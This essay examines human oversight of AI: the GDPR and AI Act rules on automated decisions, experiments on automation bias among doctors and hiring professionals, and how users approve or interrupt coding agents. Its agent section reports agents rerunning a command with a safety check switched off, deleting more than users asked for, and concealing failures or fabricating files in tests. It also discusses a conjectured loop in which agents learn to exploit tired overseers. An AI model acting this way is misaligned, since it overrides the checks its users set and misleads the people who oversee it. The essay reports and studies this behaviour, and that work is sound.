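Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects, already protects the applicants, whether or not the AI Act classifies the shop's assistant as high-risk. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of such a decision.

A business may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In its 2018 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that an employer receiving tens of thousands of applications might need automation to produce a shortlist.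 A shop with 500 applications would find that harder to argue, because a person could read them all in about three working days.

The dispute is over how much a person has to do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. The Working Party required meaningful involvement, not a token gesture, by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Clicking "approve" without reading would not be enough. A person who routinely applies the system's results without any real influence on them does not count either.

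The EU Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in SCHUFA Holding (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score, and she asked the agency how it had reached it. SCHUFA gave her general information but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a score and that its business customers made the decisions.

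The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, there could be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not object.

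The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it may not apply to the shop, but its reasoning fits quite well. If the manager refuses the bottom 480 applicants because the assistant ranked them there, the ranking has effectively determined the outcome, even though she pressed the button.

The Court did not set a percentage at which a person draws "strongly" on a score, and a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that someone did. A manager who reverses only two refusals may have read all 480 applications and found the ranking mostly sound, or she may have read only those two. Notes on her reasons for each decision, or a record of how long she had each application open, would help show which she did.

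Checking samples also has a weakness under Article 22. If the manager reads 60 of the refusals and sends the other 420 unread, a person has considered the ranking but not those 420 applicants. Article 22 protects each individual, so checking the sample probably does not make their refusals human decisions.

Human involvement has different effects under the two laws. If the manager reads every application and makes up her own mind, her decisions are no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not restrict them, but the ranking software is still high-risk under the AI Act. A provider that advertises a "human in the loop" should make clear which law it means.

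### What a non-expert user gets

Only Article 25 can lead to a legal duty to provide a stop control, because it can make Article 14 apply. The other rules can still help a user who lacks technical or subject knowledge, though mostly through her employer.

| Rule | When it applies | What it gives the shop manager | What it does not give her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act | From December 2027, if the shop turns a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use | A strong reason for her employer to buy suitable software or keep the judging of applicants in human hands | Help with lower-risk tasks |
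| Article 50(4) of the AI Act | Now, for published text on matters of public interest | A clear standard for review, and the option of a label if she cannot meet it | The knowledge to judge the text |
| Article 4 of the AI Act | Now, for any use of AI at work | Some training suited to what she already knows | A guaranteed level of skill, or time to use it |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Now, for solely automated decisions with significant effects | An argument for enough time and authority to decide each case | Protection when she acts on bad advice herself |

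When the manager applies for a loan, Article 22 protects her, and she can benefit from the SCHUFA ruling without knowing anything about credit scoring. These four rules do almost nothing for her when she asks an AI about her medicines at home. Her main remaining protection is the provider's duty to make it clear that she is using AI.

### Who should do the checking

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi complain that users have to check AI output without adequate means of doing so, and their complaint is strongest here, outside the high-risk category. A provider can put a note under the chat window that the assistant makes mistakes and that users should verify important answers. The advice is sound, but it leaves the checking to users, who often consult an assistant because they do not know the answer and may know too little about the subject to verify it.

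McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, makes a related complaint about companies that use high-risk systems. She argues that new rules require a competent human in the loop, but nobody specifies who that person is. She cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. If people paid to check AI output hand the checking back to AI, an unpaid user in a hurry is unlikely to take more care.

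The European Commission defends the narrow scope of the high-risk rules as sparing most AI systems unnecessary burdens. There is a good case for this. Someone who asks for a birthday poem can see whether she likes it, and a conformity assessment would add cost without making her safer. A provider cannot know beforehand whether a request for a summary concerns a novel or a tenancy agreement. If it attached warnings to both, users would soon learn to ignore them. Providers also cannot give every user a pharmacist's or lawyer's knowledge.

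These points are convincing against applying all of Article 14 to every chat assistant, but weaker against a few basic duties that a provider could meet once for all its users, such as explaining exactly what the stop button stops and keeping a readable list of the assistant's actions. The manager needs both when the assistant answers suppliers' e-mails, even though that task is not high-risk.

Even a low error rate can also affect many people when an assistant is widely used. If a million people a day ask it for advice that matters to them, and one answer in a thousand is seriously wrong, a thousand people a day get bad advice. Each person can check only their own answer, while the provider is much better placed to see the pattern and correct it.

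The Act classifies systems by purpose, which is a sensible basis for its heaviest duties. Basic controls may be better matched to what the assistant can do. If it only generates text, the manager can read the text before she acts, but if it has access to her e-mail, it can send a hundred wrong messages, whether about job applications or late deliveries.

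## How well people catch errors in generated output

The shop manager can read a generated text before she acts on it, but this protects her only if she notices its errors. In experiments, people often accept wrong answers from AI systems, and doctors do so even in their own field.

### Why text is harder to check than a score

The manager can't check the shop's article about children's bicycle helmets against a correct version, because the article makes many separate claims and two good articles on the subject might not share a sentence. A credit score, by contrast, is a single number that a lender can later compare with whether the borrower repaid.

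A long text also has many chances to be wrong. Suppose the article makes 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one such article in three contains a mistake. If the manager catches four mistakes out of five, about one article in 13 still goes out with a mistake.

A model's wrong sentences look like its right ones because it generates both in the same confident tone. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Relying on fluency is reasonable with human writers, whose unclear sentences often come from a poor understanding of the subject.

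Nothing in a generated text shows what it leaves out. A summary of a supplier's contract that omits the penalty clause reads just as well as one that includes it. To find the omission, a manager has to read the contract itself, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Code seems easier to check because people can run it. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that an AI agent's code is correct if it passes unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the manager asks for a spreadsheet formula for holiday pay, she can try it on an employee whose pay she knows, but it may still be wrong for someone who went part-time in June.

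Some output is quick to check. If an AI assistant finds a supplier's phone number, the user can check it by calling. Before delegating a task, users may find it useful to compare how long checking the output would take with how long the task would take to do themselves.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out. The manager makes the first kind if she refuses a good applicant on the assistant's advice, and the second if she signs the contract without knowing about the penalty clause.

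According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey traced automation bias and the related problem of complacency to how people divide their attention. Laziness is not the usual explanation, and even a conscientious manager will probably check less when customers are waiting.

People can also reject correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion or under-reliance. A manager who once caught an AI assistant inventing a supplier might later ignore its correct warning about an expired safety certificate. Telling people to distrust AI can therefore just replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

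A researcher needs two rates to measure both mistakes, rejecting a system's right answer and accepting its wrong one. The first is how often people switch from their own wrong answer to the system's right one, and the second is how often they keep their own right answer when the system is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always accepts the system's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never accepts it scores the reverse.

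### Doctors given a wrong diagnosis

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave half of the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, and they could also use ordinary medical references.

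Three physicians scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who was in which group. Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who saw flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so the loss in those cases was presumably larger than the average.

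The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, but not whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone, because no group worked without AI. The advice was also wrong in three of the six cases, which may be more often than doctors would see in practice, although so many errors should have given them more reason to be suspicious.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, compared assisted with unaided work. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer of an assistant built on the language model Llama 4 Scout and the passages it cited, and could change their answers.

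The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with the assistant. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Part of the gain may come from reconsidering the answers at all, because no group did so without the assistant.

Physicians switched to the right answer in 64% of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and the assistant was right. In the 48 cases where they had been right and the assistant was wrong, they usually kept their answer (65%), but still gave way about one time in three.

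Those 17 mistaken switches make up 2% of all 736 decisions in the study, but 35% of the decisions in which such a switch was possible. Reported rates of automation bias can therefore vary widely depending on which decisions the researchers count.

Two studies of pathologists, both with systems that were not generative, found that experts seldom abandoned a correct judgement to agree with the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts used an AI estimate to help them judge whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one to agree with the AI. In 29 others, the AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

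*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate with AI in 0.6% of 5,264 observations. The model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. Twelve observations, or one in ten of those where the model was wrong, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

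### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is closer to the shop manager's task. For the 2024 paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants.

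This AI was a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, so it was not generative either. The researchers trained it on data from 528 people who had done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. It graded each applicant and showed how much each characteristic had contributed to the grade.

The AI had two versions. The "fair" one did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A third group chose without AI.

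Participants followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. The group without AI had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair version and turned into discrimination against women with the generic version. The fair version did not reduce bias by nationality, and participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

These overseers often went against the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

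Even a weak influence on each choice changed which sex was favored overall. A manager who often overrules her AI assistant may reasonably believe she controls it and still pass on its bias.

The experiment is limited because adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a job, and because participants earned more if the person they chose performed well, whether or not the choice was fair. Real hiring may create a similar incentive, though. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

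*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the European Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the system

A non-expert user may lack knowledge of the subject, of the AI system, or of both. The shop manager knows shop work but not language models. A software engineer who asks an assistant about her medicines is in the opposite position.

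The clearest evidence on subject knowledge comes from an experiment on reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

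| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at three levels of experience did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who looked only at those cases might think experience made no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. The suggestions were categories offered by a simulated product. According to the review, the studies it found did not directly test whether fluent generated text makes automation bias worse.

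Experts can also lose their advantage just outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who relies too much on an AI agent when working in a new programming language. The shop manager might do the same with employment law. She has hired people for years, so she will recognise the terms in a generated paragraph about notice periods, but she may not realise how little of it she can judge.

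*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they stand to gain from being accurate. This could be serious for someone with a question about her medicines, because realising that she doesn't know the answer is what would prompt her to ask a pharmacist.

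There is weaker evidence that knowing about the system helps people catch errors. The doctors in the trial in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models, but wrong recommendations still misled them. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after interacting with it and being told how it worked.

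One likely reason is that people cannot identify a wrong answer from general knowledge about a system. If the manager knows that assistants sometimes invent facts, she has a reason to check the helmet article, but she needs to know about helmets to see which sentence is false. Knowing about the system probably helps her most when she can use it to decide where to look, for example if she knows that the assistant tends to skip pages it cannot read. None of these experiments varied both kinds of knowledge at once, so they cannot show how far one compensates for a lack of the other.

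### What explanations, sources, warnings and training change

Explanations have a poor record in these studies. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the AI made radiologists quicker to accept its diagnoses, right or wrong. Neither system generated text.

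An explanation can help people catch a mistake only if wrong answers come with visibly worse explanations than right ones. This may not be the case with language models. A model asked why it ranked an applicant 312th can generate a plausible reason whether or not the ranking was sound.

Links to sources look more promising, because a reader can check them. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the physicians judged whether each cited passage supported the assistant's answer before making their final choice. The table shows how often that choice was correct.

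| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong at first: physician adopts the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Assistant wrong, physician right at first: physician keeps the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the sources seemed supportive, the physicians made better use of good advice but were much worse at resisting bad advice. A passage can be about the right disease and even the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question. They did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that contained that fact, though they were told to judge the sources separately from the answer.

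The lower row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing the answer. Some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The study therefore shows that misplaced confidence in a source is associated with a wrong change of mind, but not that it causes one.

On this evidence, sources are worth consulting. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one source supportive, the assistant was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they found none. But non-experts may benefit less from them. Chanda and colleagues mention research in which citations raised people's stated trust in generated answers even when the citations were random. For the helmet article, a link helps the manager if she opens it and finds the sentence that proves the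 claim.

Warnings about particular answers have had some success. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three language models from different families.

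The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small or quite large. The trial tested the traffic light and the overall accuracy figure together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, since the accuracy figure is the same for sound and faulty recommendations.

This kind of warning does not depend on the reviewer's knowledge, which makes it attractive for non-experts. But if the three other models share the first model's mistake, a green light makes the mistake more convincing. This kind of warning also differs from asking a model how sure it is. Chanda and colleagues note that language models are not good at flagging when people should distrust their output.

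The evidence on training is mostly indirect. Every doctor in the Pakistan trial had been trained, so the trial shows that trained people remain vulnerable but not whether untrained people would have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when paired with AI-literacy training. None of this work tests the short courses for office or shop staff that many employers are likely to offer under Article 4 of the AI Act.

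### Green's objection to oversight policies

If reviewers miss many errors, a rule that requires human review may do little to protect people. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some emphasise that officials may depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

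Green identifies two flaws in policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. People cannot do what the policies expect of them, and the policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can escape responsibility, although the official never had a realistic chance of catching the error.

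There can be a legal incentive to do this. The EU proposed and later withdrew a directive on liability for harm caused by AI. As Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing*, the proposal left out systems in which a person played a role. That gave companies a reason to claim there was a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. Similarly, the shop's owner could answer any complaint from an applicant by saying that a person had approved the refusal.

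Green would require an agency to first show that it is appropriate to use an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can test its reviewers far more easily than an outsider can. The approach fits less well outside government. A shop does not answer to voters and cannot run a trial before filling each vacancy, although a provider that sells to thousands of shops could run one for all of them.

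Green's proposal also has a drawback if the existing human decisions are bad. The dermatology physicians got 29% of their answers wrong when they worked alone. While an agency waits for proof that people can oversee an algorithm, it keeps making its old mistakes, and nobody asks for proof that those decisions are sound. A fair test would compare the number of people wrongly treated under the current process with the number wrongly treated when a person reviews the algorithm's output.

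### When a person improves the result

People catch some errors. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine, who are critical of most oversight, mention drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger, child welfare workers who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and the many users who have spotted false statements from ChatGPT. These examples don't show how many errors the same people missed.

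A trial in real consultations, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is also somewhat reassuring. Some physicians received a chatbot's assessments before seeing their patients, and the researchers looked for signs that they had copied them. A classifier could hardly tell these physicians' notes from those of physicians who had received no assessments, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests the physicians did their own thinking, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

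Catching errors is not enough to make review worthwhile, because a reviewer can also spoil results that were right:

**gain from review = errors corrected − correct results spoiled**

Suppose the shop's assistant misjudges 30 of 500 applicants. The manager corrects half of these mistakes (15) but wrongly reverses 2% of the 470 sound results (about 9), so her review leaves the shop with about 6 fewer mistakes. If a better assistant misjudges only 10 applicants, she corrects 5 mistakes but wrongly reverses about 10 sound results, so her review adds about 5 mistakes overall. The results get worse if long use of the assistant weakens her judgement.

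According to Wilson and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found the same pattern. People and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The combination fell short of the AI where the AI was better than the people, but brought gains where it was not. There were also losses when people and AI made decisions and gains when they created something.

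People working with an assistant can do better than they would alone and still do worse than the assistant. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were right in 70.8% of decisions without the assistant and 82.6% with it, while the published counts imply that the assistant itself was right in about 87.5%.

In an earlier trial, the main problem seems to have been that physicians relied too little on a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians the model and their usual references, and others only the references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores for the 50 physicians of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. The physicians evidently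 did not use much of what the model could offer, perhaps because they had little practice in asking it questions.

How people and AI work together may matter as much as the model. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional references did, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

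These comparisons favour the AI in one respect, because someone has already written up the case, picked out the relevant facts and settled on a right answer. The shop's applications are less tidy. The manager may know things the assistant doesn't, such as that an applicant's last employer closed down or that a former colleague speaks well of her. Many of the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought their value lay in judging such individual circumstances. An override is more likely to improve the decision if it is based on information the assistant lacked than if it is based on a general feeling about the applicant.

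Human review can also serve purposes other than accuracy. An applicant may want someone to hear her side and take responsibility for the decision, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives some weight to that. But a business that keeps a reviewer for this reason should not claim that the review also makes results more accurate unless it has counted how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many she introduces.

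## Approving and interrupting AI agents

The shop manager can make an AI agent ask for her approval before each step, or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Most of the evidence on how well people approve steps or interrupt agents comes from programmers, who account for much of agent use so far.

### What a yes permits

Suppose the manager tells her assistant to clear out old job applications. The model generates a request to delete a folder called "Applicants" on the shop's shared drive. The program around the model checks her settings, which require her consent for deletions, and pauses. She sees an approval prompt with the folder's name, a sentence saying that the files are out of date, and three buttons: allow once, always allow, and refuse.

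To answer well, she needs to know what is in the folder. It may include last month's applications, which she would need if an applicant she had turned down asked for a review. She also needs to know whether a colleague uses the folder and whether the drive keeps deleted files for a while. The prompt shows none of this. She could open the folder and look, but that takes longer than clicking, and the agent may ask twenty more questions.

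The explanation is the least reliable part of the prompt because the model wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of what they had done, including reports that concealed failures. Anthropic built an automatic check to replace most of the approval prompts in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check receives the user's messages and the agent's exact commands, but none of the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. The manager, by contrast, can read the explanation but probably not the command.

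Choosing "Allow once" permits everything a command does, which may be more than the user had in mind. Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In another, a user wanted to cancel a computing job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. Both commands would have looked relevant to anyone who only glanced at an approval prompt.

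Choosing "Always allow" also approves requests the agent has not yet made. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written at least one standing permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these permissions let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command.

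A refusal does not end the run. The program passes it back to the model, and the agent may try another route. It might move the folder to an archive, which would suit the manager. But Anthropic's log also includes an agent that reran a command with the safety check switched off after the command had failed that check.

### Approval fatigue

After many approval prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. If a manager has clicked "allow" forty times and nothing has gone wrong, she has good reason to expect the next click to be fine too.

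Anthropic reported in a 2026 article that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because if one proposed step in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of the steps. To test whether users read the prompts, a researcher has to include some that users should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it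 missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work and may have approved commands more readily. The drop over a session is also hard to interpret, because the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, which now runs the automatic check by default for many customers and lets agents work longer without a pause. Still, 86% of the testers approved an obviously dangerous command, and the true rate would have to be far lower to count as good supervision.

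Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

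When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is easier to judge than a command because the user only has to know what she wants. A manager who doesn't understand a deletion command can still see that a plan to "remove all applicant records" is wrong.

The automatic check has the opposite weakness. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Only the manager knows what she meant by "old applications". Anthropic warns that the check should not replace careful human review when the stakes are high, and that someone who examines every action would arguably be worse off with it.

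In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the automatic check would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. The shop manager may therefore see far fewer prompts, but the published tests cover only Claude Code.

### From approving to interrupting

Programmers seem to move away from step-by-step approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

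Experienced users may have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic describes a steady build-up of trust, but notes that Claude Code required approval for every action by default at the time, so some people may have changed a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work, which goes wrong more often. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The figures also don't measure how often people should have interrupted.

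Approving an agent's actions and watching it work can fail in different ways. An approval prompt fails when the user says yes without thinking, which leaves a record that the user consented.

A person who only watches an AI agent has to notice problems without being alerted to them, and some damage may already be done by the time she does. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who complain of having to "babysit" an agent's output and who lose touch with the code they are supposed to review.

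Neither method helps much with harm that builds up over many steps, such as a run of refusals to people with career breaks.

Almost all of these figures describe people using a programming tool. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering also accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's service for outside developers. Programmers can usually read the command in front of them, and their tools keep earlier versions of their files. The shop manager can't review or take back a letter that has already gone to an applicant, so she may not be safe copying the habits of someone with 750 sessions of practice.

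### Seven months of code reviews

Fatigue within a session might wear off overnight, but a habit can last. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such a habit among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The study, which is independent of the companies that sell the agents, covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

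The reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' proposed changes in the earlier part of their records and 36.8% in the later part. The rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

Approval may instead have risen because the agents got better. The main ones all received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. They offer several reasons to suspect habit. Approval rose more clearly with a reviewer's experience than with the date, although the two increase together for any one reviewer and are hard to separate. The proposed changes did not become smaller. Reviewers in the same projects became less inclined to approve code written by people, so they had not become more lenient in general. But this last pattern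 would also be expected if the agents had improved and the people had not.

Yu and colleagues rely mostly on the fall in comments, arguing that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because better code gives even an attentive reviewer less to write about. The study shows that people's behaviour changes as they review more of an agent's work, but showing that they had become careless would require counting the faults in the code they approved.

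### The irony of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 irony of automation is that people get less practice at a task once a machine does most of it. This matters most when the machine fails, because its operators then have to take over and may also know too little about its current state. Mitchell and colleagues extend this idea to AI agents. They argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires, and that training could then make the agents harder to supervise. Some steps in their argument have much more evidence than others.

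| Step in the argument | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| People who hand over a task lose skill at it | An observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI; early brain-recording research on people who write essays with AI | Some support, but none of it from supervising agents |
| People who mostly watch lose track of what the system is doing | Research on older kinds of automation; developers' own accounts | Well established for older systems, early for agents |
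| Their approvals become less careful | Anthropic's testers; the code reviews | Fairly good within a session, ambiguous over months |
| Training on careless approvals makes output easier to approve and harder to judge | Research in which users preferred models that flattered them | Conjecture |
| Agents learn which faults people overlook | Tests in which agents hid failures or fabricated files | Conjecture |

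In the shop, the assistant shows the manager a summary of what it is about to do. Late in the day, she approves a short, confident summary at once but hesitates over one that lists five doubtful applicants. If the provider counts quick approval as success and trains the model on it, the model will generate more short, confident summaries. The next manager then sees fewer of the doubts that might have made her stop and read. This can happen without anyone intending it, because approval is easier to measure than careful judgement.

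Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, which would arise only if developers treated such approvals as evidence of success. They note that companies train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users behave, but they report no case in which anyone has observed the whole loop. Their worry that agents could learn to exploit inattention is even more speculative. Agents have concealed failures in tests, but an agent would have to predict when its overseer is tired to take advantage of it, and no test they cite shows an agent making such a prediction.

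The slogan "Oversight degrades the overseer" also combines two problems. Clicking through prompts tires the shop manager, but she may recover after a night's sleep. She also gets worse at judging applicants because the assistant now reads the CVs, and her judgment would decline even if she never saw a prompt. She would stay in practice if she supervised by reading a good share of the applications herself. The evidence therefore counts more against handing over the whole task than against supervision itself.

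### Will people adapt, or tools improve?

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will get used to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This difference is real, but it doesn't make adjustment impossible, and the users who interrupt Claude Code more often as they gain experience may be an example of it. Users can also adapt in ways that weaken oversight. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether.

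Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that explanations and detailed logs still need an alert reader and can even increase misplaced trust. An interface also can't give a tired employee a break. This is a good reply to proposals for more explanation, but a weaker one to tools that take over the routine check, since Anthropic's tool blocked six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Mitchell and colleagues also want automatic checks to do some of the checking. But if a machine handles the easy cases, the manager gets only the rare and difficult ones, with less practice than before, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

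Mitchell and colleagues argue against the expectation that oversight will become unnecessary once agents reliably do what people want, because nobody has demonstrated this and current rules require oversight now. An agent that serves people with conflicting needs will also disappoint some of them however well it works. The shop example supports their argument, since even a perfectly obedient assistant would have to know whether the manager wants the quickest appointment or the fairest one, and she may not have decided.

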